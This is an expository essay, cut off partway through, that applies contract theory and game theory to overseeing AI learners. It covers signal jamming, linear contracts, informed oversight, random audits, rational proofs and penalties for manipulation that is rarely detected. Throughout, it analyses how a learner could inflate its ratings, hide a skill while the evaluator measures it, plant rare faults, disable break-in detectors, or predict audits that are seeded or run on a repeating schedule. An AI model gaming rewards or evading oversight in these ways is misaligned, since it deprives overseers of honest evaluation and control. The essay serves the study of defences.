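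Incomplete contracts still work quite well between people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room and doesn't mention vases. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it. She knows that courts and customs fill the gaps in her contract, and that if she broke the vase she would face a bill, a bad reputation or guilt. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

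This suggests that an evaluator could replace a list of methods with a general rule against raising feedback without doing better work, and apply the rule to each new method as it comes to light. People deter fraud in much this way, since a new kind of swindle can still be punished. The evaluator doesn't have to foresee a method, but someone still has to detect it. If only 5% of uses come to light and each gains the learner 0.5, the penalty spread has to exceed 10. The learner also has to recognise that the rule covers its new method, either through foresight or because earlier penalties have taught it to generalise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need this ability, but they don't claim to know how to build it.

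They also draw on work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that strong incentives for one task can damage performance on another that is harder to measure. A school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward test scores, since teachers whose pay depends on scores may neglect creative problem-solving. Similarly, a garage that pays mechanics for each repair gives them a reason to mislead customers about which repairs they need, because the garage can count repairs easily but can't easily check the diagnoses. How much the mechanics mislead customers depends partly on how much the garage pays per repair.

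### Manipulation that fools nobody

An evaluator that knows enough about manipulation can sometimes correct for it without preventing it. Holmström (1999) showed how in a model of managers' careers. Employers judge a manager's talent from her results and pay her more if they think she is more talented, so she puts in extra effort to appear so. Employers expect this and allow for it, so they aren't fooled, but she can't stop, because they would take her weaker results as a sign of less talent. Economists call such hidden distortion signal jamming. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some mathematical errors in Holmström's paper and found its results qualitatively unchanged.

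The idea carries over to feedback, with inflation of a rating in place of the manager's extra effort. Suppose the learner produces work of quality $q$ and inflates its rating by $m$, so that apart from random error the evaluator sees $q+m$. Inflation costs the learner $m^2/2k$, where a larger $k$ means that inflation is easier. The evaluator subtracts the inflation it expects and multiplies the result by a weight $b$ to get the reward. The learner can't change the amount the evaluator subtracts, so it chooses $m$ to maximise

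$$b\,m - \frac{m^2}{2k}.$$

Another unit of inflation brings $b$ in reward and costs $m/k$. The learner stops when these are equal, at $m = bk$. An evaluator that knows $k$ can compute this inflation, subtract it, and recover the true quality on average.

With $b$ and $k$ both equal to 1, the learner inflates by 1 and the evaluator subtracts 1, so the learner incurs a cost of 0.5 and gains nothing. If it stopped inflating while the evaluator kept subtracting, it would save 0.5 in cost but lose 1 in reward. The learner therefore keeps manipulating even though the evaluator isn't fooled.

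Now suppose the true $k$ is 3 but the evaluator still assumes it is 1. The learner inflates by 3 and the evaluator subtracts 1, leaving 2 uncorrected. In general, the uncorrected inflation is $b$ times the difference between the true and assumed values of $k$. The last column below gives the effect on the learner compared with a world where nobody inflates or corrects ratings.

| True $k$ | Assumed $k$ | Inflation | Amount subtracted | Uncorrected inflation | Net effect on learner |
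|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | +0.5 |

Skill at inflation hurts the learner if the evaluator knows about it and helps if the evaluator doesn't. A learner that plans ahead therefore has a reason to hide this skill, for example by inflating less while the evaluator is estimating $k$.

The evaluator here knows that the learner can inflate ratings and is wrong only about how easily, so Harsanyi's technique applies. If it thinks that $k$ is equally likely to be 1 or 3, it subtracts 2. This correction is right on average but off by 1 in each case, which matters if the evaluator is comparing learners. A learner with a $k$ of 3 and work of quality 5 gets a corrected rating of 6, while a learner with a $k$ of 1 and work of quality 6 gets 5, so the worse work is rated higher.

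An evaluator may not need to estimate $k$. If it knows the true quality of some of the work, it can measure the total inflation by comparing that quality with the ratings, and this includes inflation from methods it has never thought of. Using this measurement to correct the other ratings is reliable only if the learner inflates them by the same amount. The evaluator could also commit to a smaller weight, which would reduce the inflation itself.

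### Paying a share of the output

*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) gives the best argument that an evaluator can do without a complete list of the learner's possible actions. In Carroll's model, a principal pays an agent for work and sees the output but not the action that produced it. The principal knows only some of the actions available to the agent and has no idea how likely the others are, so it judges each contract by the worst that could happen under it.

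Carroll's solution is to pay the agent a fixed share of output. Suppose the agent receives one third, and the principal knows of an action that would leave the agent with an expected 400 after costs. The agent will choose an action unknown to the principal only if it also leaves him with at least 400 on average. The principal receives twice what the agent is paid, so it can expect at least 800 whichever action the agent chooses.

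The best share balances two considerations. A larger share makes the agent more demanding about which actions are worth taking, but leaves less for the principal. Suppose the principal knows of one action, which produces an output of 10 and costs the agent 2.5. With a share $\alpha$, this action is worth $10\alpha - 2.5$ to the agent, so he won't choose anything that pays him less than that. The principal keeps $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ for every unit it pays him, and its guarantee is

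$$G(\alpha) = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,(10\alpha - 2.5) = 12.5 - 10\alpha - \frac{2.5}{\alpha}.$$

The guarantee is largest where its slope, $-10 + 2.5/\alpha^2$, is zero. This gives a share of 0.5 and a guarantee of 2.5.

| Agent's share | Known action's value to agent | Lowest possible output | Principal's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
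| 0.8 | 5.5 | 6.875 | 1.375 |

For a known action with expected output $y$ and cost $c$, where $y$ exceeds $c$, the best share is $\sqrt{c/y}$ and the principal's guarantee is $(\sqrt{y}-\sqrt{c})^2$. In the example, if the agent takes the known action, the principal gets 5, twice its guarantee.

Carroll proves that no contract of any other form gives a better guarantee. Suppose, for example, that the principal instead pays a bonus of 5 whenever output reaches 8, and nothing otherwise. The known action is again worth 2.5 to the agent. But he may also have a free action that produces 8 slightly more than half the time and 0 otherwise. He would prefer this gamble, and the principal would get only about 1.5 on average. With a half share of output, the agent would turn the gamble down because it would be worth only about 2 to him.

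Carroll shows that the guarantee is the same if the principal allows for just one unknown action, so the result doesn't depend on the agent having vast hidden abilities. Offering the agent a menu of contracts doesn't improve the guarantee. Choosing among contracts at random might, but Carroll leaves open how best to do this.

### Faked output and catastrophic actions

Carroll's trade-off changes in AI training because a reward is only a number, so the developer can raise the learner's share as high as it likes without losing anything. In the example, the learner's output is at least $10 - 2.5/\alpha$, which is 7.5 when the share is 1 and 9.75 when the reward is ten times the output. If the developer can measure the output it wants, it can reward that output and doesn't need to know how the learner produces it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe something similar when they compare "selling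 the firm to the agent" with giving a robot the true human utility function.

Carroll's principal sees the true output, but an evaluator sees a rating or test result that the learner may be able to manipulate. Suppose the learner gets half the measured output and finds a free way to fake 6 units. Faking earns it 3, compared with 2.5 for the known honest action, and the principal pays 3 for nothing. If the principal knew that no action could overstate output by more than 2, it would still be guaranteed 0.5, down from 2.5. If output could be overstated by 2.5 or more, this reasoning would no longer guarantee it anything. Yet the principal has no obvious way to bound how much methods it hasn't thought of could overstate output.

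The guarantee also depends on how much harm an action can do. Carroll sets the lowest possible output at 0, so the principal can lose no more than it pays the agent. If the lowest output is negative, Carroll's method still works, but the agent's share applies to all output above that minimum, so the principal in effect pays the agent for not causing harm. With a worst possible output of −100, the best guarantee in the example is a loss of about 21. The guarantee becomes negative once the worst possible harm exceeds about 5.6, little more than half the value of the known action. Beyond that point, a principal that cares only about the worst case would do better not to use the agent.

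Carroll warns that his model doesn't suit cases in which the agent might get a very large private benefit from a bad action, such as stealing all the output. In the example, no contract guarantees the principal anything if that benefit could reach 7.5.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists this gap among its open research problems. In its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, AISI notes that Carroll's result assumes away actions that could severely harm the principal, such as corporate sabotage, and says that work on AI shouldn't exclude them. It asks which mechanism is best when a developer must trade off the probability of harm against the model's usefulness.

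Restricting the learner is one way to make that trade. Suppose limiting the learner's access reduces what the known action produces from 10 to 8, at the same cost, and reduces the worst possible harm from 100 to 2. Carroll's formula, adjusted for the harm, then gives a guarantee of 0.5 instead of a loss of about 21. The developer can claim this guarantee without a full list of the learner's actions, but it must be right that none of them, including those it has never thought of, can cause more than 2 units of harm.

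## Does the evaluator need as much computing power as the learner?

An evaluator that knows every method of manipulation may still reason less well than the learner. To deter manipulation, it has to audit unpredictably and recognise any manipulation it audits. A weak evaluator can make its audits unpredictable by tossing coins. Recognising manipulation is harder, and even an evaluator with far more computing power than the learner can fail at it.

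### Judging work without knowing how the learner made it

The reward is the evaluator's estimate of how good an output is. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a page from a wiki on AI alignment, gives a condition under which such rewards steer the learner correctly. Let $U(y)$ be the true value of an output $y$, and $B(y)$ the evaluator's estimate, which the learner receives as its reward. The learner picks the output with the highest expected $B(y)$. This is also the output with the highest expected $U(y)$ if, given everything the learner knows, the expected error

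$$E[B(y) - U(y)]$$

is the same for every output it could produce. The evaluator can misjudge individual outputs badly, as long as the learner can't foresee which ones it will overrate. Oversight is adequate when it meets this condition. Informed oversight is the problem of getting the evaluator to know whatever the learner knows about the value of an output.

A smarter evaluator doesn't automatically meet the condition, because the learner does some of its own thinking while producing the output. Suppose a developer wants original paintings. The learner's own designs would earn 6 out of 10 for appearance, while a close copy of an obscure painting from its training data would earn 9. The evaluator knows far more about art but has never seen that painting. If it suspects that one submission in ten is a copy, it might take 10% off every score, but the copy would still earn 8.1 against 5.4 for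 the original. If the learner looked up the painting during the task, a log of its searches would reveal the copying. But if training left the painting's features in the learner's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, the evaluator would need new techniques to find them.

In another of Arbital's examples, no realistic amount of computing power would help the evaluator. The example uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. SHA-256, a standard one, turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Suppose the evaluator wants a string that SHA-256 does *not* produce from any short input beginning with 111. The learner is supposed to toss 256 coins and write down the results. Instead it chooses 100 random bits, puts 111 in front of them and runs the function once, which it could do on a laptop. The string looks random either way.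 To detect this, the evaluator might have to try $2^{100}$ inputs, which would take about 40,000 years at a billion billion inputs per second.

If the evaluator wanted a string that *did* come from such an input, the learner could prove that it did by showing the input. A comment on the Arbital page points out this difference. In some tasks a short proof can show that an output is good, and a learner rewarded for good outputs has a reason to supply it. But in other tasks a short proof can only show that an output is bad, so the learner has every reason to withhold it.

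### Rewarding only what the evaluator understands

An evaluator could give a low score to any output whose merits it can't verify, and ask the learner for an explanation. This would block many tricks, but it would also make the learner much less useful. Suppose a learner that defends a computer network has found from records of millions of past attacks that a certain settings change prevents break-ins. The evaluator may be unable to find the pattern even with the same records. If it rejects every such change, the learner can do little that the evaluator couldn't have done alone.

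The evaluator can't safely accept the change just because similar changes have worked before. "Worked" means only that the evaluator noticed no break-ins afterwards, and the learner can ensure that by disabling whatever detects them. An explanation from the learner isn't enough either, because the learner will explain why the change is good, and the evaluator needs to know why it might be bad. The evaluator also can't neatly separate the outputs it understands from those it doesn't, because nearly every action has some consequences that the evaluator foresees and some that it misses.

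People approve their own plans without fully understanding them, but an evaluator needs to do more than ask how much it would like a learner's plan if the idea had been its own, because its own ideas don't come from a search for whatever would impress it most. Suppose one plan in a million looks excellent to the evaluator but does harm. An evaluator that thinks up ten plans has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including a harmful one of this kind. A learner that searches ten million plans for the one that looks best will find about ten. Training can perform the same search, since it tries out many ways of thinking and reinforces whatever earns high scores, including habits that happen to exploit a flaw in the evaluator.

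Access to the learner's reasoning would help, although Arbital notes that the evaluator would then have to understand something about how the learner's mind is organised. The Alignment Research Center hopes to build tools that can determine whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons". Without such tools, extra computing power helps the evaluator only where the evaluator can use it to recover what the learner knows.

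### Audits that reasoning cannot predict

The evaluator's other task is much easier. Suppose it waits until the learner has submitted an output, then tosses two coins and audits the output if both land heads. The learner's best estimate of the chance of an audit is 25%, however well it reasons. The exception is a learner that can see the coins beforehand or influence them. (A learner might also recognise a test from other clues, which is a separate problem.) The audit rate $a$ in the condition $a\,d\,S \ge g$ therefore doesn't fall as the learner becomes more capable.

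Random audits also let an evaluator with few resources concentrate them. Suppose the evaluator has, on average, a tenth as much computing power per output as the learner uses. If it audits 1% of outputs, it can use ten times as much as the learner on each one. With perfect detection and a gain of 0.5, the penalty spread would have to exceed 50 to deter manipulation. This tradeoff is worthwhile if more computation would expose the manipulation, but it doesn't help with the SHA-256 string.

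Truly random bits are easy to generate in these quantities. At two coin tosses per output, a million outputs need two million bits, or 250 kilobytes. To use fewer of them, computers often stretch a short random seed into a long sequence that only looks random, but an evaluator that does this gives the learner something to predict.

Theorists have studied this risk in repeated matching pennies. In each round, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Auditing is similar because the learner does best if it is honest in exactly the rounds that the evaluator audits. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (2011) considers players whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of rounds. In long games, such players can come very close to equilibrium with few truly random bits if and only if one-way functions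 exist. According to *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015), if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient opponent can at some stage predict and exploit a player that has too few random bits for the number of rounds.

An evaluator that stretches a seed relies on one-way functions being hard to reverse, the same difficulty that stopped it from reversing SHA-256 in the earlier example. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A learner that discovered how to reverse them could predict the audits, but only if the evaluator had stretched a seed instead of using 250 kilobytes of random data.

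### What it takes to beat a repeating schedule

An evaluator might also draw up one random schedule of audits and repeat it indefinitely. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (working paper 1991, journal article 1993), Ben-Porath asks how much stronger an opponent must be to profit from that kind of limitation. Each player uses a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the machine's move, and that state and the opponent's move together determine the next state. Players may choose their machines at random before the game, but the machines themselves are deterministic. A player's payoff is its average over infinitely many rounds.

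Suppose the weaker player's machine has $n$ states and the stronger player's has $Q(n)$. Ben-Porath proves that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the stronger player's advantage disappears in the limit if $\ln Q(n)/n$ goes to zero as $n$ grows. Any fixed power of $n$ meets this condition, even $n^{100}$. The weaker player defends itself by drawing $n$ moves at random from its equilibrium mixed strategy, building them into its machine and playing them in a loop.

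A large enough machine does win. Ben-Porath constructs one that first identifies its opponent and then responds as if it could see every move in advance. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (2020) calculates that, for odds and evens, which is matching pennies under another name, this construction needs $n^{2n+2}2^n$ states against an opponent with $n$ states. That is about $10^{25}$ when $n$ is 10. Far fewer states are enough, since *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) places the threshold for complete prediction in matching pennies near $2^n$. When $n$ is large, a player with $2.001^n$ states wins almost every round, and one with $1.999^n$ states falls only a little short of that.

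An exponential gap protects a weak evaluator less than it seems to, because the number of states is a misleading measure of capability. A machine with $b$ bits of memory has $2^b$ states, so $2^n$ states amount to only $n$ bits. In effect, the stronger player has to be able to memorise the loop. A machine with a billion states has about 30 bits of memory, which is 3% of what a loop of 1,000 audit decisions requires, but any computer has the 125 bytes needed to store the whole loop. If a learner finds out afterwards which of its outputs the evaluator audited, it can beat a simple loop by recording those decisions until they start to repeat. A loop of a million decisions takes only about 125 kilobytes to store.

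Ben-Porath's result also concerns memory more than reasoning. He measures how complicated a strategy is to carry out, not how hard it is to find, and assumes that each player can consider every strategy its machine allows. The result therefore supports random choice as a defence, but it does not guarantee that a weak evaluator can withstand a learner with a better memory. If the evaluator tosses fresh coins for each output, its choices no longer repeat in a loop that the learner could memorise.

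### Paying for an answer that the evaluator cannot check

An evaluator can sometimes give a learner a reason to answer truthfully even when the evaluator couldn't find the answer itself. Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, consider a prover with unlimited computing power that wants to earn as much as possible, and a verifier limited to polynomial-time computation. The verifier designs its payments so that the prover earns the most, on average, by giving the correct answer.

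The formula "$z$ is true, and so is at least one of $x$ and $y$", for example, has three variables, so there are eight ways to set them to true or false. Three of these satisfy the formula, so the true fraction $p$ is 3/8. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ settings. The verifier can check one quickly, but for large $n$ it can't check them all.

The prover states a fraction $q$. The verifier then sets each variable by tossing a coin and checks the formula once. Let $b$ be 1 if that random setting satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. A simple quadratic rule pays

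$$1-(q-b)^2.$$

The coin tosses give $b=1$ with probability $p$, so the prover's expected payment is

$$1 - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = 1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2.$$

The prover's answer affects only the last term. A wrong answer costs it $(q-p)^2$ on average, and it earns the most by setting $q$ equal to $p$. The rule is therefore a scoring rule, a payment formula under which stating one's true belief maximises expected payment. Azar and Micali's own formula pays exactly twice as much in every case. For the formula with three variables, the simple version gives these payments:

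| Stated fraction | Payment if the test satisfies the formula | Payment if it doesn't | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 3/8 (true) | 0.609 | 0.859 | 0.766 |
| 4/8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.375 |

One random test can't confirm that the fraction is 3/8. The verifier believes the answer only because any other answer would have earned the prover less. Azar and Micali show that, with this kind of payment, a single message from the prover is enough for any problem that involves counting solutions, as long as each solution is easy to check. A conventional one-message proof, which has to convince the verifier without payment, can't do as much unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Paying the prover loses this advantage if the two sides can exchange many messages.

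The prover only has to find the answer, and the verifier does very little work, so for questions of this kind the evaluator can have far less computing power than the learner.

### When the difference in payment vanishes

With three variables, a miscount of one changes the stated fraction by 1/8 and costs the prover 1/64 of the maximum payment. With 20 variables there are about a million settings, so a miscount of one changes the fraction by about a millionth and costs about $10^{-12}$ of the maximum payment. To make that mistake cost the prover one cent, the verifier would have to offer a maximum payment of about €11 billion.

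Rational proofs assume that a prover will respond to any difference in payment, however small, but a real service provider may ignore small differences. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018), in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, see this as one of the main obstacles to using rational proofs in practice. They design protocols in which a wrong answer loses the prover a larger share of the budget. The strongest guarantee, a loss that doesn't shrink as the problem grows, covers a narrower class of problems that still includes many useful optimisation problems. They also show that if the expected payments for "yes" and "no" cases are far enough apart, the verifier can accept or reject the claim without using payments.

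Larger payments take no extra resources in AI training, but they don't help a learner that has to discover the difference in payment through experience. Making the payment ten billion times as large also makes it vary ten billion times as much from test to test. Suppose a learner compares the true count with a miscount of one on the same random tests, with 20 variables and a true fraction near one half. The difference in payment averages $10^{-12}$, but on individual tests it is about a millionth either way. The learner would need roughly a trillion tests to detect the average difference, while the evaluator could find the exact count by checking about a million settings of the variables.

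The same holds for larger errors. To notice an error of size $\varepsilon$ from payments alone, a learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ tests, and with that many tests the evaluator could itself estimate the fraction about as accurately. The payments therefore save the evaluator work only if the learner already knows the answer. The learner must also either foresee how much a false answer would reduce its payments or have learned from other questions to report what it believes.

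Azar and Micali also point out that a prover facing several questions in a row might lie now if the lie leads to more profitable questions later. They solve this by shrinking the payment for each successive answer, so that total future earnings are worth less than the smallest possible loss from lying now. In the example with three variables, the second answer would count for 1/65 as much as the first, and the third for 1/65 as much as the second. With 20 variables, a miscount of one in the second answer would reduce the prover's payment by about $10^{-24}$.

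### Other ways to gain

The quadratic rule makes truth the best answer for a learner that gains only from the payment. Suppose the learner has written a program and reports the fraction $q$ of possible inputs on which it works. The evaluator runs the program on one random input and pays by the quadratic rule, but users also favour programs with high reported fractions, which is worth $0.02q$ to the learner. It now maximises

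$$0.02\,q - (q-p)^2,$$

and so reports $p + 0.01$. Overstating the fraction by 0.01 brings in an extra 0.0002 and costs 0.0001. Near the truth, the outside gain grows in proportion to the lie but the cost grows with its square, so a small enough lie always pays if the answer can vary finely enough. Multiplying the payment by 100 shrinks the exaggeration to 0.0001 without eliminating it.

A learner that can influence the test can earn even more. An honest answer earns $1-p(1-p)$ on average, which is 0.75 when $p$ is one half and 1 when $p$ is 0 or 1. If the learner can arrange for the evaluator to draw only inputs on which the program works, it can say that the test will succeed and collect the full payment. Its answer then predicts the test correctly but misrepresents the program. Azar and Micali's protocol prevents this by using coin tosses to choose which setting the verifier checks, so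 the prover can't influence the choice.

Many questions that matter to an evaluator can't be tested this way. The quality of a painting or a research plan isn't the average result of many small checks that the evaluator can sample and judge. Debate, in which models argue against each other before a judge, and peer prediction, which rewards a model according to how its report relates to other models' reports, are attempts to evaluate answers without such a test. Even for software, the method works poorly when the danger lies in rare cases. If the learner plants a fault that one input in a million triggers, its penalty for claiming that the program is perfect is only $10^{-12}$.

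### Whether capability sharpens the response to incentives

The small size of payment differences may be less of a problem as learners improve. A careless prover ignores a loss of $10^{-12}$, but a very capable one could calculate it and act on it. If so, the assumption of perfect rationality becomes more realistic as the learner surpasses the evaluator, and weak incentives work better on a superhuman learner than on a mediocre one.

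This is plausible for a learner that foresees payments and tries to maximise them. But a learner that can calculate a difference of $10^{-12}$ need not care about it, and training that depends on noisy rewards may never have given it a reason to. An exact response also makes the evaluator's mistakes more expensive. Consider the earlier inspection game, with a penalty spread of 2 and an evaluator that has committed to auditing 26% of outputs with perfect detection. If manipulation gains the learner 0.5, as the evaluator believes, honesty is better by 0.02. If the true gain is 0.54, manipulation is better by 0.02. A common way to model imperfect responses makes the probability of honesty

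$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the advantage of honesty and $\lambda$ measures how sharply the learner responds to it.

| Sharpness $\lambda$ | Honest outputs if the gain is 0.5 | Honest outputs if the gain is 0.54 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 45% |
| 100 | 88% | 12% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

An 8% error about the gain from manipulation matters little with a blunt learner, but it determines whether deterrence works with a sharp one. The evaluator can protect itself by leaving a margin for error. If it audits 30% of outputs, honesty is still better by 0.06 when the true gain is 0.54. The sharp learner is then almost always honest, while the blunt one is honest 65% of the time. A more capable learner can therefore be easier to deter if the evaluator's margin is large enough.

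Even a slight bias in the verifier's coins can make an exact count wrong. Suppose a formula has 20 variables, and the bias raises the chance that a random setting of them satisfies the formula by one millionth. A prover that responds perfectly to its payments will then give a count that is too high by one.

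## Can a learner be deterred from manipulation that leaves no trace?

Unpredictable audits and carefully designed payments can deter manipulation only if the manipulation changes what the evaluator is likely to see. If inspectors can't tell a forged tram ticket from a real one, neither higher fines nor more inspections will discourage forgery. Game theorists study this problem in repeated games with imperfect monitoring, where players can't see each other's actions and have to rely on signals that those actions make more or less likely.

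### Identical signals earn identical rewards

Suppose the evaluator sees a signal $s$, such as a test result or a log, and pays a reward $r(s)$ that depends on it. The learner expects

$$\sum_s \Pr(s\mid\text{honest})\,r(s)$$

from honest work and

$$g+\sum_s \Pr(s\mid\text{manipulation})\,r(s)$$

from manipulation. If every signal is equally likely in both cases, the two sums are equal and manipulation is better by $g$. The evaluator can choose any rewards it likes, but each change affects both sums equally.

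Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, gives the example of a worker who can work, shirk or play solitaire. A monitor who checks on him gets a good signal if he works or plays solitaire, and a bad one if he shirks. A bonus for good signals discourages shirking, but it pays as much for solitaire as for work. Rahman proves more generally that, if payments can be as large as necessary, a contract can sustain a pattern of behaviour exactly when no player has a profitable deviation that leaves the probability of every signal unchanged.

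Deterrence can work even when signals are noisy. In 1994 the economists Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin published a folk theorem, which shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation because they would lose future benefits by cheating. Their players see only imperfect public signals, but Li (2012), in *A Folk Theorem with Virtually Enforceable Actions*, notes that those signals are rich enough to reveal profitable deviations. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements*, apply the theorem to firms that agree to tell one another about security breaches. Each firm would rather conceal its breaches, but even an imperfect rating of the firms' reports can sustain disclosure if the firms are patient. *Designing Efficient Resource Sharing For Impatient Players Using Limited Monitoring* (2013)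 assumes that, when there are only two signals, every profitable deviation makes the bad one at least slightly more likely.

A learner might also combine methods so that their traces cancel out. In another of Rahman's examples, a worker's assigned task produces a good signal half the time. He prefers two other actions, one that always produces a good signal and one that never does. If he tosses a coin to choose between them, he gets good signals at the same rate as if he had done his task. But suppose there is a second test in which the assigned task produces a good signal only a third of the time, while the other two actions produce the same signals as before. If the evaluator secretly switches between the tests, no single mixture of the two actions matches both rates. Payments that depend on which test the evaluator used can then keep the worker to his task.

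Secret variation also helps with an evaluator that skips its audits. In Li's version of the problem, an inspector can fake reports instead of inspecting. Suppose real inspections give a good report on 90% of honest work and 20% of shirking. If the worker always works, an inspector who never looks can write good reports 90% of the time undetected. If the worker occasionally shirks on secret instructions, the inspector can't match both rates without looking. Rahman observes that airport security managers do much the same when they superimpose images of bombs on screeners' displays.

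Whether manipulation leaves a trace therefore depends partly on which tests the evaluator runs. The impossibility result applies fully only when no test the evaluator could run would distinguish manipulated work from honest work.

### Larger penalties for rarer detection

Adding false alarms to the inspection game shows how much of a difference the evaluator needs. Let $\varphi$ be the false-alarm rate. A learner that manipulates gains $g$ and expects to lose $a\,d\,S$, while an honest learner expects to lose $a\,\varphi\,S$. Honesty is at least as good as manipulation when

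$$a\,(d-\varphi)\,S \ge g.$$

If the detection and false-alarm rates are equal, the left side is zero whatever the penalty spread. If there are no false alarms, a large enough spread can make up for a low detection rate, as long as that rate is above zero.

In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders builds a proposal on the second case. The evaluator finds a check that catches forbidden actions with some probability, however small, and imposes a penalty inversely proportional to that probability. Any action the learner knows to be forbidden then has a negative expected reward. Saunders quotes Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must grow as it becomes less certain.

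In Saunders's main example, a learner has to write an original essay using a library far too large for the evaluator to read. The evaluator picks some books at random and checks whether the essay copies them. Suppose the library has 100,000 books and the evaluator picks ten. If the learner copied one book, the evaluator has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking it. If the penalty for being caught is 10,000, the expected penalty is 1, which is enough to deter the learner if it would gain 0.5 by copying.

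The same idea works, in theory, for the string that the learner was supposed to produce by tossing coins but secretly made with SHA-256. The evaluator can guess one of the $2^{100}$ possible inputs and run the function on it once. The guess has almost no chance of matching the string, but a match would be nearly conclusive, because an honest random string is far less likely to produce one. If cheating gains the learner 0.5, the penalty has to exceed about $6\times10^{29}$ to deter it. This would keep a learner honest if it foresees the penalty and maximises its expected reward, but a learner that is shaped by training and lacks foresight will almost certainly never experience the penalty, even over a trillion outputs.

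False alarms penalize honest work, so deterring manipulation takes a much larger spread. Suppose the evaluator audits every output, with a detection rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 4%, and manipulation gains the learner 0.5. If the evaluator considers only the detection rate, it will set the spread at about 10. Manipulation then breaks even on average, but honest work loses 0.4, so the learner does better by manipulating. The evaluator needs a spread of 50 to remove that advantage, and an honest learner then loses an average of 2 per episode.

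| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Spread needed | Honest learner's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 0.56 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 10.2 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 4% | 50 | 2 |
| 5% | 4.9% | 500 | 24.5 |
| 5% | 5% | impossible | – |

At the smallest sufficient spread, the honest learner's loss is $g\varphi/(d-\varphi)$, which depends on the ratio of the detection rate $d$ to the false-alarm rate $\varphi$ but not on the audit rate. An evaluator that rarely detects manipulation but almost never raises a false alarm can therefore deter it with little loss to honest learners.

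To keep an honest learner from refusing to answer, the evaluator can offset the average loss of 2 by adding 2 to the reward for every answer. This doesn't affect the comparison between honesty and manipulation, but the rewards remain very noisy. Even with a spread of 100, where honesty earns 0.5 more on average, a learner that relies on experience would need about 3,400 honest outputs and as many manipulative ones before the difference in average reward was as large as its typical random error.

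### Judging a long record

The evaluator can penalize honest learners less by judging many outputs together. Li traces the idea of linking payments over time partly to the economist Roy Radner, who in 1981 proposed punishing persistently poor performance instead of each bad result. In 10,000 audits at the rates above, an honest learner triggers about 400 alarms and one that always manipulates triggers about 500, and each count typically varies by only about 20. Suppose the evaluator imposes a single penalty of 5,200 if the total exceeds 450. An honest learner exceeds this limit less than 1% of the time, so it loses an average of about 0.003 per output. A learner that always manipulates exceeds it about 99% of the time, so its expected penalty is larger than the 5,000 it gains.

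Unlike separate penalties for each alarm, this scheme fails to deter moderate manipulation. If the learner manipulates only a tenth of its outputs, it gains 500 and triggers about 410 alarms. Its chance of exceeding the limit rises to about 2%, which adds less than 100 to its expected penalty, so the learner still benefits. Judging more outputs together also doesn't help if manipulated and honest outputs trigger alarms at exactly the same rate.

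### Caps, over-caution and unrecognised manipulation

Rahman acknowledges that unlimited payments are arguably unrealistic, although Becker and other economists rely on them. Developers often clip or rescale rewards to keep training stable, which limits the effective penalty. If the spread can't exceed 2 and manipulation gains the learner 0.5, the detection rate has to exceed the false-alarm rate by at least 25 percentage points, even with universal audits. Saunders's proposal can't help when the gap between the two rates is smaller.

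Large penalties can also discourage good work. Saunders imagines a learner choosing whether to write about Shakespeare or an obscure blog post. So many people have written about Shakespeare that an honest essay may resemble several existing books. With the library above, suppose a Shakespeare essay has a 5% chance of looking copied from twenty books. Its expected penalty is about 1, the same as for deliberately copying one book. The learner may therefore choose the blog post even if the evaluator would find an essay on Shakespeare far more useful.

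The proposal also doesn't reliably deter a learner that doesn't recognise an action as forbidden. If the learner thinks there is a 10% chance that a method counts as manipulation, it expects only a tenth of the intended penalty. Saunders adds that such a learner has an incentive to choose actions that would be hard to detect if they turned out to be forbidden, whereas he would prefer it to minimise the chance of doing anything forbidden. The evaluator could encourage this by adjusting the penalty to each action's detection probability, but Saunders concedes that it usually won't know those probabilities. Using a low estimate would still deter actions the learner knows to be forbidden, but would make the learner somewhat too cautious.

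Saunders also considers showing the evaluator random messages in the hope that one will explain how the learner is being deceptive. He warns that some messages might convince the evaluator that safe actions are forbidden, so this approach could increase false alarms as well as detection.

### Evaluators who see only the log

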